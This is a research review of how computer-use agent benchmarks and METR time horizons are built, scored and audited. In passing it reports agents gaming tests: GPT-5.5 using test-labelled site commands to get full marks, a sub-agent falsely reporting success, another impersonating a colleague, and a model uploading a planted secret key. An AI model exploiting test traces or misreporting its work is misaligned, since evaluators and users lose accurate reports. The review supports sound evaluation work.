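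Some faults got through anyway. In the visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 dealt with the shortfall and submitted the corrected application, but lost points because of a fault in how the checker standardises values. The team also reviewed runs by four models and flagged a possible mismatch between the real and recorded state of the task in 31% to 43% of them. This label covers expired sessions and unexpected resets as well as scoring faults, and marks only a plausible cause. Even so, the share is high enough that a single failed run is weak evidence about the agent. The team publishes corrections in a new release and leaves the old one unchanged, because scores are comparable only within a release.

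### Live websites or controlled copies

Live websites are realistic, and testers don't have to build them. But they change, block automated visitors, and keep traces of earlier runs, and a tester can't reset a real bank account or change the contents of a real shop. Xie and colleagues made OSWorld's Google Drive tasks optional, so two published OSWorld scores may not cover the same tasks.

Copies solve these problems but take a lot of work to build, and agents can exploit traces of the test left in them. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to choose a hotel suite on a booking site. GPT-5.5 had trouble with a moving pop-up and unresponsive buttons, so it searched the site's code and found internal commands labelled with the task number. Real booking sites also have internal commands, but without test labels. GPT-5.5 used one of the labelled commands to open the checkout directly and received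 full marks.

Xu and colleagues took a middle way by running real open-source products on their own servers, with GitLab for code, ownCloud for files, Plane for project management and RocketChat for messages. Agents have to handle the complexity of software that companies use, including a welcome pop-up in ownCloud that one agent could not close, but testers can still reset everything. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark for agents with large sets of tools, builds on this environment because it is closer to real applications than the alternatives and offers more possible actions. However, testers can only use products they can host themselves, which rules out most banks and airlines.

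Controlled sites are better for comparing agents, but they leave out some of the disruptions that matter most on the open web. Adding a few live tasks would help predict how an agent will cope there.

### Clear instructions and simulated colleagues

Real requests are often vague, but a task can be checked only if success is clearly defined. Xu and colleagues wrote instructions clear enough for a human worker to finish the job without asking the person who assigned it for clarification. They gave some of the missing information to simulated coworkers, and the agent deals with these coworkers over the company's chat system in 41 of the 175 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays each coworker from a profile that lists a name, role and responsibilities.

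In one task, the agent completes a section of a tax form using two data files and the official instructions. It has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. The checker tests whether all 16 answers are right and whether the agent contacted the correct person. The simulated colleagues could introduce errors, but the team examined runs of all 41 tasks and found only one affected by an unclear role description.

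The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. That model is long out of date, but some of the failures show why colleagues are worth including in the tasks. One agent asked a coworker named Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi, and the agent ended the task without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the right person in the chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name. Agents also did worse on administrative and financial tasks than on software engineering, though many people would find software engineering harder. Xu and colleagues had no human baseline, so it's unknown how many of the failed tasks an ordinary employee would have completed.

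OSWorld 2.0 leaves more for the agent to work out. The original OSWorld told agents not to ask questions, while the new version lets them consult the simulated user. The team makes an instruction more precise or removes the task if it can't define the range of acceptable results and a model can't judge them reliably from a checklist. Whatever an instruction leaves out therefore has a definite answer, either in a file or from the user. A request such as "make this presentation more convincing" has no such answer. Xu and colleagues left out creative work, such as brainstorming new products, for much the same reason.

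### Repetition, and why the parts must depend on each other

Some office work is long just because there is a lot of it. Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Marathon*, built 100 tasks of this kind, such as entering a stack of receipts into one expense report or marking a class's exam papers. They describe the workflow as

*M* = {*m_pre*, *m_1*, *m_2*, ..., *m_N*, *m_post*}

Here *m_pre* is the preparation, such as entering the employee's name. Each *m_i* is a *subtask* that handles one item, such as a receipt, with similar steps every time. *m_post* is the closing work, such as completing a summary and sending the form. The task gets longer as the number of items, *N*, grows. Most tasks take a person 50 to 200 steps. The instruction gives only the overall goal, so the agent has to work out the subtasks itself.

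| | Single fields correct | Subtasks correct | Whole tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human testers | 88.4% | 80.5% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with built-in computer use | 68.3% | 51.4% | 11.5% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 33.5% | 23.4% | 2.8% |

GPT-5.4 got about half of the subtasks right but rarely finished a whole task. In one run it entered two of five documents into an insurance form, then moved on to the closing email, where it typed the subject into the address field and never pressed send. Other agents skipped the summary section, or stopped early because they took a success message for one invoice to mean the whole job was done. The human figures are a little odd, since completing a whole task should be harder than completing its parts. They could still be correct if people's mistakes were concentrated in the tasks with the most items.

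Splitting the job among several agents, an obvious remedy, lowered the share of correct subtasks from 25.3% to 16.0% when Wu and colleagues tried it with Agent S2.5 and GPT-5. One agent prepared the form and wrote an instruction for each item, a fresh agent handled each item, and a final agent did the closing work. In one run, the first four agents entered their receipts correctly. The fifth deleted the uploaded receipts because it thought they were wrong, looked for the file in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth found a form with all the numbers filled in and only the upload left to do, so it uploaded its own receipt and reported success.

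A human demonstration of how to process a few items helped much more. It raised the share of correct subtasks to 41.2% when the job wasn't split, but only to 27.4% when it was. So much of the problem was that the agent didn't know how to handle a single item properly, which splitting doesn't fix. The experiment is weaker evidence against splitting in general, since each new agent started without knowing about earlier mistakes. A system that checked every item before moving on might do better.

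The items in these tasks are separate pieces of data, but they go into the same form. A receipt entered in the wrong field can displace the next one, and one wrong amount makes the total wrong. If the items were independent, a tester could calculate the success rate for the whole job from the rate on one item, so the long task would cost more and add almost no information. It also wouldn't show whether an agent can work for hours, because a user could give each item to a fresh agent.

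The expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* can't be divided so neatly. An agent that only filled in the form would lack the codes from the guide, the totals from the receipts and the employee number from the old claim. An agent that finished its part before the late email arrived couldn't correct its work. Parts of a task can also depend on each other within a single program. In another task, the agent has to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a 3D design program, and the holes, walls and central cylinder all have to fit together. In one 202-step run, the agent produced a bracket that looked right but had the wrong cylinder diameter, and it scored 0.35.

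Dependence between steps also limits what a tester can learn, because an agent that gets stuck early never shows whether it would have noticed the late email or asked the right question. Scoring many separate conditions in the final state recovers some of this information. OSWorld 2.0 also reviews the runs of three models and records whether each agent handled a particular challenge, failed because of it, or never really faced it. GPT-5.5, for example, reached a passing score in a browser game by writing a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. The paper marks the challenge of reacting to a moving screen as untested in that run, even though the agent passed.

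## Grading tasks by difficulty

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better on the revised OSWorld than on OSWorld 2.0, mostly because the tasks differ. Neither score means much to a reader who doesn't know how hard the tasks are, so test designers grade them by difficulty. Some count steps or applications, some sort tasks into levels or divide them into milestones, and METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person.

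### Steps, levels and milestones

Steps are easy to count, but they aren't equally hard, and the count depends on what qualifies as a step and which route the agent takes. The count for a typical spreadsheet task falls by more than half if everything done between two looks at the screen is one step, and an agent that writes a script may need only one. Counting applications assumes that moving between programs is the hard part. It often is, and the agents in the 2024 OSWorld study did badly on tasks that span several programs. But an agent also failed the metal bracket task in OSWorld 2.0, which mainly needs one program.

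Levels set by the designers combine several such features. GAIA, which Mialon and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of questions for general AI assistants, each with a short answer that a program can check. A Level 1 question needs at most about five steps and one tool, such as a web browser. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. These counts assume that the agent follows the route the question's author had in mind. If a search turns up a page with the answer on it, a Level 3 question may take no more steps than a Level 1 question. The levels also only rank the questions, so they don't show whether the gap in difficulty between Levels 2 and 3 is larger than the one between Levels 1 and 2.

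OS-MAP, a desktop benchmark from 2025, grades 416 tasks in 15 applications on a five-level scale of automation. At higher levels, the agent has to handle more by itself. The scale resembles the five levels that Feng and colleagues named after the user's role, but theirs describe how much freedom a developer gives an agent rather than what a task demands. OS-MAP assumes that a task is harder if it leaves more to the agent. That fits the expense claim, where the agent has to find out for itself what is missing. It fits the bracket less well, because the engineering drawing leaves little to decide and the agent still got the diameter wrong.

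Milestones measure how far an agent gets through a task. Scoring by milestones assumes that each one is weighted correctly and that an agent that has met most of them is most of the way to finishing the job. The second assumption is often wrong, as it was for GPT-5.4 on the repetitive office work in OS-Marathon. Milestones help distinguish between agents that all fail a task, but they don't put different tasks on a common scale.

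Tasks can be graded by how long they take a person, on the assumption that longer tasks are also harder for agents. One reason to expect this, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. There are obvious exceptions, such as renaming a thousand files, which takes hours by hand but a second with a script. METR excludes many of these cases by accepting only coherent pieces of work that can't be split into independent parts. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

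Grading tasks by how long they take people can also work for models of very different ability, whereas most benchmarks are too hard for old models or too easy for new ones. Anyone with the results can check the method's assumption that agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer.

### Timing the experts

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two Berkeley statisticians.

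METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's estimate.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. In HCAST, its largest task set, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Because failed attempts are discarded, the recorded times come only from people who completed the task, who may well be faster than those who didn't.

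METR's task times describe people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few real jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the same ratios applied, a task that METR lists at two hours could take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. METR advises thinking of the listed times as those of a new hire or a freelancer.

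METR then has each agent attempt every task six times. A program scores each run, and a threshold converts any continuous score into a pass or fail.

### From success rates to a time horizon

The next step is to fit a curve that gives the agent's probability of success, *p*, on a task that takes people *t* minutes. METR uses a logistic curve:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. *α* describes how able the agent is, and *β* describes how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, lengthening a task from 5 to 10 minutes lowers the odds by the same factor as lengthening it from 5 to 10 hours. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so a dozen crossword puzzles don't count as a dozen independent tasks.

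The *50% time horizon* is the value of *t* at which the curve passes through *p* = 0.5. The log-odds there are zero, so *t* = 2^(*α*/*β*). The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the odds of success are four to one.

These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR published a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes from METR's report on the model. The chance of success on an eight-hour task follows in four steps:

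1. The log-odds are 0 at 137 minutes and ln 4 = 1.386 at 25 minutes.
2. From 25 to 137 minutes is a factor of 5.48, which is 2.45 doublings.
3. The slope *β* is therefore 1.386 / 2.45 = 0.565, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.565), or 0.57. *α* comes to about 4.0.
4. Eight hours is 3.5 times 137 minutes, or 1.81 doublings. The log-odds are −0.565 × 1.81 = −1.02, which gives a success rate of about 26%.

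The same calculation works for any other length:

| Human time | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

The curve falls early and then flattens. If the risk of a fatal mistake were instead constant for each minute of human work, as in the earlier calculation with a 95% success rate per step, an agent with the same 50% point would succeed on 80% of 44-minute tasks and only 9% of eight-hour tasks.

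The long tail exists partly because tasks of equal length differ a lot in how well they suit the agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If repeated runs were independent and succeeded at the fitted rate, a model's runs on a task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time. They actually did so 83% of the time. So the 26% is better read as GPT-5 being able to do about a quarter of eight-hour tasks than as a one-in-four chance on each of them.

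Someone who wants an agent to do important work unsupervised would rather know its 99% horizon, which is about 29 seconds on this curve. METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it would take many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

### METR's three suites

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks in March 2025. The 66 shortest were single decisions that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST supplied 97 tasks that take from one minute to about 30 hours, and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, supplied seven that take eight hours each. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making an existing program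 for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

The researchers ran 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 and plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons followed a similar trend but were about five times shorter. GPT-5, measured later, had nearly the same ratio between its two horizons.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of those, one fewer than before, and the rest have estimated times.

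The revision shows how much a horizon can change for the same model. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

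The estimated length of task that GPT-5 completes half the time thus rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. The new interval extends to eight hours, so GPT-5 might complete half of all eight-hour tasks, though the older curve predicts a 26% success rate on them.

METR also moved its tests to different software, which accounts for part of the change. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes in the new software, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to chance, though o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better in the old software.

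Because the figures for older models fell and those for newer models rose, the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old figures for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

Within weeks the suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026). She had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too conservative. She advised against taking the 12 hours literally. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops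 to one half, and researchers can locate it only if the suite has enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data fit a horizon of 15 hours almost as well as one of 50. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite includes tasks with much longer estimated human times and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the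 news site The Information for the finding that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

The one-week figure comes from a secondary source, and because intervals can be as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, it is best read as a rough order of magnitude. The doubling time of about 110 days falls within the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for the trend since 2023. Results from the new suite therefore support the faster recent trend, but they aren't clear evidence of further acceleration. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from their own trend that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon that starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

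### Where the scale is uneven

Under METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They replaced the straight line with a curve that could bend but never turn downward, and used the same curve for all the models. The more elaborate of their two versions also gives each task its own difficulty, which human time only partly predicts, and allows tasks from the same family to be harder or easier together.

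They fitted the curves to some of the task families and used them to predict success on the others. Both versions predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures, though the margins were often within the statistical uncertainty.

The curve is nearly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

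It also affects the 80% horizons of newer models. GPT-5's 80% horizon, 25 minutes, lies inside the flat stretch, where success changes little with task length, so a slightly better or worse set of runs could move it a long way. The slope in the worked example depends on this horizon, so the 26% for eight-hour tasks is less certain than it looks.

METR's chart seems to track a general ability at software tasks quite well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these points almost matched METR's published horizons, and were closer to them than the horizons from the improved curve were.

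METR's method could not detect the bend because it fits a straight line. There could be another bend among the longest tasks, which the November suite depends on, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the pattern should continue for tasks that take several days.

### Errors in the human times

Nguyen and Fithian assume the human times are correct. Nine days after METR published its November results, the independent analyst ErnestScribbler examined what happens if those times are wrong (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026).

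METR's calculation treats the human completion time for each task as exact, even when it comes from two or three attempts or a guess, and leaves out people who failed the task.

Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals on model horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because when many people fail a task, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty. A systematic error would have the largest effect. If all the recorded times were too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes could then be anywhere from about an hour and a half to a little over eight hours, before counting any other source of error.

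The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is because, if a horizon grows as *h* = *h₀* × 2^(*d*/*D*), where *d* is the date and *D* the doubling time, an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor changes *h₀* but not *D*. Even a tenfold error amounts to only 3.3 doublings, so it would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by just under two years at the 2025 pace, or by one year at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

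An error that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't rule out. The times recorded for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks. This would hide some of the growth, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

The doubling time is therefore the steadier number, but it still depends on the starting year. In Time Horizon 1.1, it is 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on the year chosen. Changing the tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth and shifted the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. A single horizon is a weak basis for comparing two models of similar strength, or for deciding whether an agent has passed a fixed number of hours, unless the intervals are well apart.

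### What a horizon doesn't measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not to how long an agent can work unattended, as people often assume. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent can also be much slower than a person, as Agent S2 was on a simple formatting job, and an agent stuck in a loop can run all night without finishing anything. A test of how long agents stay on course would have to record the agents' own running time, which METR's formula does not include.

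Another mistake is to assume that a horizon measured on one kind of work applies to another. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. An agent can solve all of the HCAST tasks from a command line, so the horizon measures little of its ability to find the right button on a screen. Horizons on desktop tasks have been shorter. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

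The scale may not work in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite an attempt by METR to apply it to questions about videos, where how long a question took humans was only weakly related to AI success, and another study that found the same for a broad range of paid work. A horizon can still be calculated from such data, but it is of little use if agents fail short tasks about as often as long ones.

Even within computing, horizons vary widely with the type of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about research work inside their companies. At 80% success, the chart-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the estimates from a different index of AI capability, not from METR's direct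 measurements. Still, a gap of roughly that size would not be surprising, since METR's own contractors and maintainers differed by a factor of up to 18 on the same jobs.

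## Deciding whether the agent succeeded

Every success rate and time horizon is calculated from judgments about whether the agent completed each task. Testers make these judgments in four main ways. They can write a program that inspects the final state, split the result into weighted checkpoints, ask a language model to judge, or score the steps the agent took. Many benchmarks combine these methods.

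### Checking the final state

One OSWorld task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The checker inspects the saved file, which is quick and gives the same result every time. But there is an empty line between the two paragraphs, and its spacing changes if they are selected together but not if they are formatted one at a time. Both methods do what the user asked, but a checker that accepts only one version of the file fails one of them.

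The example comes from XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), an account of how the lab repaired its own benchmark. The lab had spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before it released OSWorld in April 2024. AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. The problems had several causes:

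- Websites changed. One task, for example, relied on an export option that speedtest.net later removed.
- Instructions had more than one meaning. "Fill all blank cells" could cover every empty cell in a sheet or only a certain range.
- Checkers rejected valid solutions. One task asked the agent to join two tables without specifying what to do with the second header row. Another asked for a custom background in VS Code, a code editor. Its author believed this was impossible, so only an agent that gave up could pass, but an extension makes it possible.
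- Slow programs spoiled the starting state. A setup script pressed the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line, which worked only if the document had finished loading.

The lab changed the checker instead of the task where it could, to keep scores as comparable as possible. The new checkers accept several correct versions, allow some variation in colour, and ignore harmless differences such as a missing dollar sign. Some document comparisons now return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. These looser checks may also let a real mistake through.

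XLANG Lab says users had little reason to report errors. Some just fixed the tasks in their own copies, or changed them to get higher scores.

### An audit of 150 failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) examines 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The OSWorld runs come from the repaired version of that benchmark. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed every run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

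| Benchmark | Kind of task | Runs | Checker errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, with images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Business records | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
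| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work. One WebArena agent correctly listed five book recommendations and was still marked as failing. In another seven runs (4.7%), the task was broken. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information, and an AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA.

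The kind of checker seems to matter. WorkArena's checkers read specific database fields, which leaves less room for interpretation than comparing sentences. But finding no errors in 24 runs is still compatible with a true error rate of around 10%. The overall error rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 22%. On the 104 runs reviewed by both models and both groups of people, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer.

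Checker errors have a modest effect on a strong agent's score. If an agent has a recorded OSWorld score of 80% and 14% of its failures are checker errors, as in the audit, its true score should be about 83%. That share probably rises as agents improve, because they pass more of the sound tasks and the faulty ones make up more of the remaining failures. A gap of a few points between two leading agents may therefore be due more to checker errors than to a difference in ability.

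The audit covers only failures, so it can't show how many passes were undeserved. *OSWorld 2.0* describes one such pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to complete a machine learning project and upload the code to GitLab. It came across a secret key that the testers had planted in the code, treated the key as an ordinary part of the program and uploaded it with everything else. The main checker gave the model full marks, and only a separate safety check, which doesn't affect the score, found the key.

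An agent can also reach the right result by breaking the rules, for example by skipping a required policy check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". A checker that examines only the final state will miss it unless the violation leaves a trace that the checker's author thought to look for.

Dong and colleagues derive design rules for each stage of a test:

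1. *Tasks.* Replay a sample before release to confirm that the tasks can be solved. Version tasks, environments and checkers together, and retire tasks that have gone stale.
2. *Environment.* Fix and publish the versions of the operating system, programs and harness, and state what the agent may look up online.
3. *Scoring.* Check exactly what the instruction asks for. Accept every solution that meets it, try the checker on both correct and incorrect results, and publish how often it rejects correct ones.
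4. *Reporting.* Release the screenshots, tool outputs and timestamps along with the score, and give a cause for each failure.

The audit directly supports releasing screenshots. Without them, GPT-5.5 found 8 checker errors instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. The scoring rule is the hardest to follow because a request for a purple background has no exact boundary for a program to check.

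### Weighted checkpoints

A single pass or fail is too crude for a job that takes two hours, because an agent that does nothing gets the same zero as one that forgets an attachment. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore divides each result into checkpoints. There are 27.25 per task on average, or about 2,900 in total. If *c_j* is 1 when the result meets checkpoint *j* and 0 when it doesn't, and *w_j* is the weight of that checkpoint, the score for a task is

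*s* = Σ *w_j c_j* / Σ *w_j*

The partial score is the average of *s* over all tasks. Binary completion is the share of tasks with *s* = 1. Epoch AI uses binary completion in its chart of the benchmark.

The checker tests all the checkpoints on the final state, so the agent can complete them in any order. In the expense claim, an agent could upload the receipts before or after entering the amounts, and could correct an early mistake without losing points.

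The team's audits for undeserved passes and failures also cover partial credit. Reviewers look for ways to earn points without doing the work, such as editing browser storage or a project's metadata, and coding agents write tests that try these shortcuts.

Even with sound checkpoints, readers can easily mistake a partial score for the share of the work's value that the user receives. In one task, a user who is scared of spiders wants them blacked out of a 19-second video of a game. An agent scored 0.69. Its black boxes covered most of the spiders, but at about 8.5 seconds the box was on the wrong side of the picture and left a spider in full view. For this user, the edited video may be little better than the original.

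Comparing the partial score with binary completion shows how an agent's successes are distributed. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. Suppose that every task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and that the agent met each one independently with probability *p*. It would complete a task with probability *p*^27, so

*p* = 0.206^(1/27) ≈ 0.94

The agent would need to meet about 94% of the checkpoints, so its partial score would also be about 94%. If it met each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would complete 0.548^27 of the tasks, or about one in 11 million. Varying the checkpoints' difficulty would not make the independence assumption fit, because for a given average probability, the chance of meeting all of them is highest when they are equally difficult.

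The successes must therefore be concentrated in some of the tasks. Opus 4.8 got everything right in 20.6% of the tasks, which contributed 20.6 points to its partial score. The remaining 34.2 points came from the other 79.4% of tasks, where it averaged 43%.

One reason is that some tasks are much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Checkpoints within a task also tend to fail together, since an agent that misses a late email updating a figure will use the old one throughout. Each task was run only once, so the results can't show how much each reason contributes.

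The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 an average of 42% on the tasks it didn't complete, almost the same as Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 completed only 13.0% of all the tasks, so the two agents differ mostly in how often they finish.

Strict completion also lets small checker errors add up. If each of 27 checkpoints had a 1% chance of rejecting correct work, a flawless agent would be credited with completing only 0.99^27, or 76%, of the tasks. Its partial score would still be 99%. Strict completion is closer to what a user wants, but the partial score is less sensitive to faults in the test, so both are worth reporting.

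### Language models as judges

Some checkpoints call for judgement, such as whether an edited image looks right or an email suits the occasion. *OSWorld 2.0* leaves these to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These checkpoints make up 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task. The model answers yes-or-no questions from a checklist instead of choosing a grade. Before using a prompt for the judge, the team tests it on correct results and on wrong results that could easily pass for correct.

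The team also compared four judges with human labels, using three states from each of 20 tasks. Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human labels on 98.5% of the checkpoints, and the other three judges agreed on 93% to 95%. Two of those three were sometimes stricter than the people. Judgements about text were generally more reliable than those about images.

Judging a whole run is much harder, because the evidence may be in any of several hundred screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) compares judges of web tasks with human labels. Of the runs that people had failed, two earlier judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, passed at least 45% and 22% respectively. The paper's own judge passed between 1% and 8%, and it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

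They credit the whole design for this improvement. This kind of judge first writes a list of criteria. Early versions often added requirements the user had never mentioned. They also wrote criteria that depended on each other, so the agent lost points several times for one early mistake. The final version writes the list before it sees the run, so it can't adapt the criteria to what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.

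The judge gives separate scores for process and outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't order it because the shop requires a login gets full credit for process but fails on outcome. Scoring the outcome requires assumptions about what users will tolerate. Rosset and colleagues assume that most people would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying a warranty they hadn't asked for. This assumption is sensible, but a stricter judge would produce different scores.

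Judges also miss some successes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which tests 30 judges on 931 runs by phone agents, finds that some rely too heavily on the last screenshot and overlook earlier evidence. Sometimes the screenshots don't show the success at all, as when an agent deletes an item from a database and the screen doesn't change. The best judge for one benchmark may not be the best for another. The judge that did best on five of the six benchmarks came ninth on AndroidWorld, where it was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the best judge.

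*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that model judges systematically fail to recognise when an agent falsely claims to have finished, and that a much simpler classifier can detect these claims. A program that reads the database isn't affected by what the agent claims, which is a good reason to use a model as the judge only where a program can't do the job.

### Scoring the steps

Even a perfect check of the final state doesn't show where a run went wrong. In one failed WorkArena run from the July audit, the agent clicked "All results" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Repeating an action that had no effect was the most common cause of failure, accounting for 36 of the 122 genuine failures. Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could flag such runs by looking for repeated actions with unchanged screenshots, though it would have to allow for slow pages.

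Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *OSWorld-Pro* by scoring progress throughout the run. They divide 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. One task, preparing a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation for a quarterly business review, has 13. Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours adding 67,264 labels to recorded runs. For each step, they marked which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

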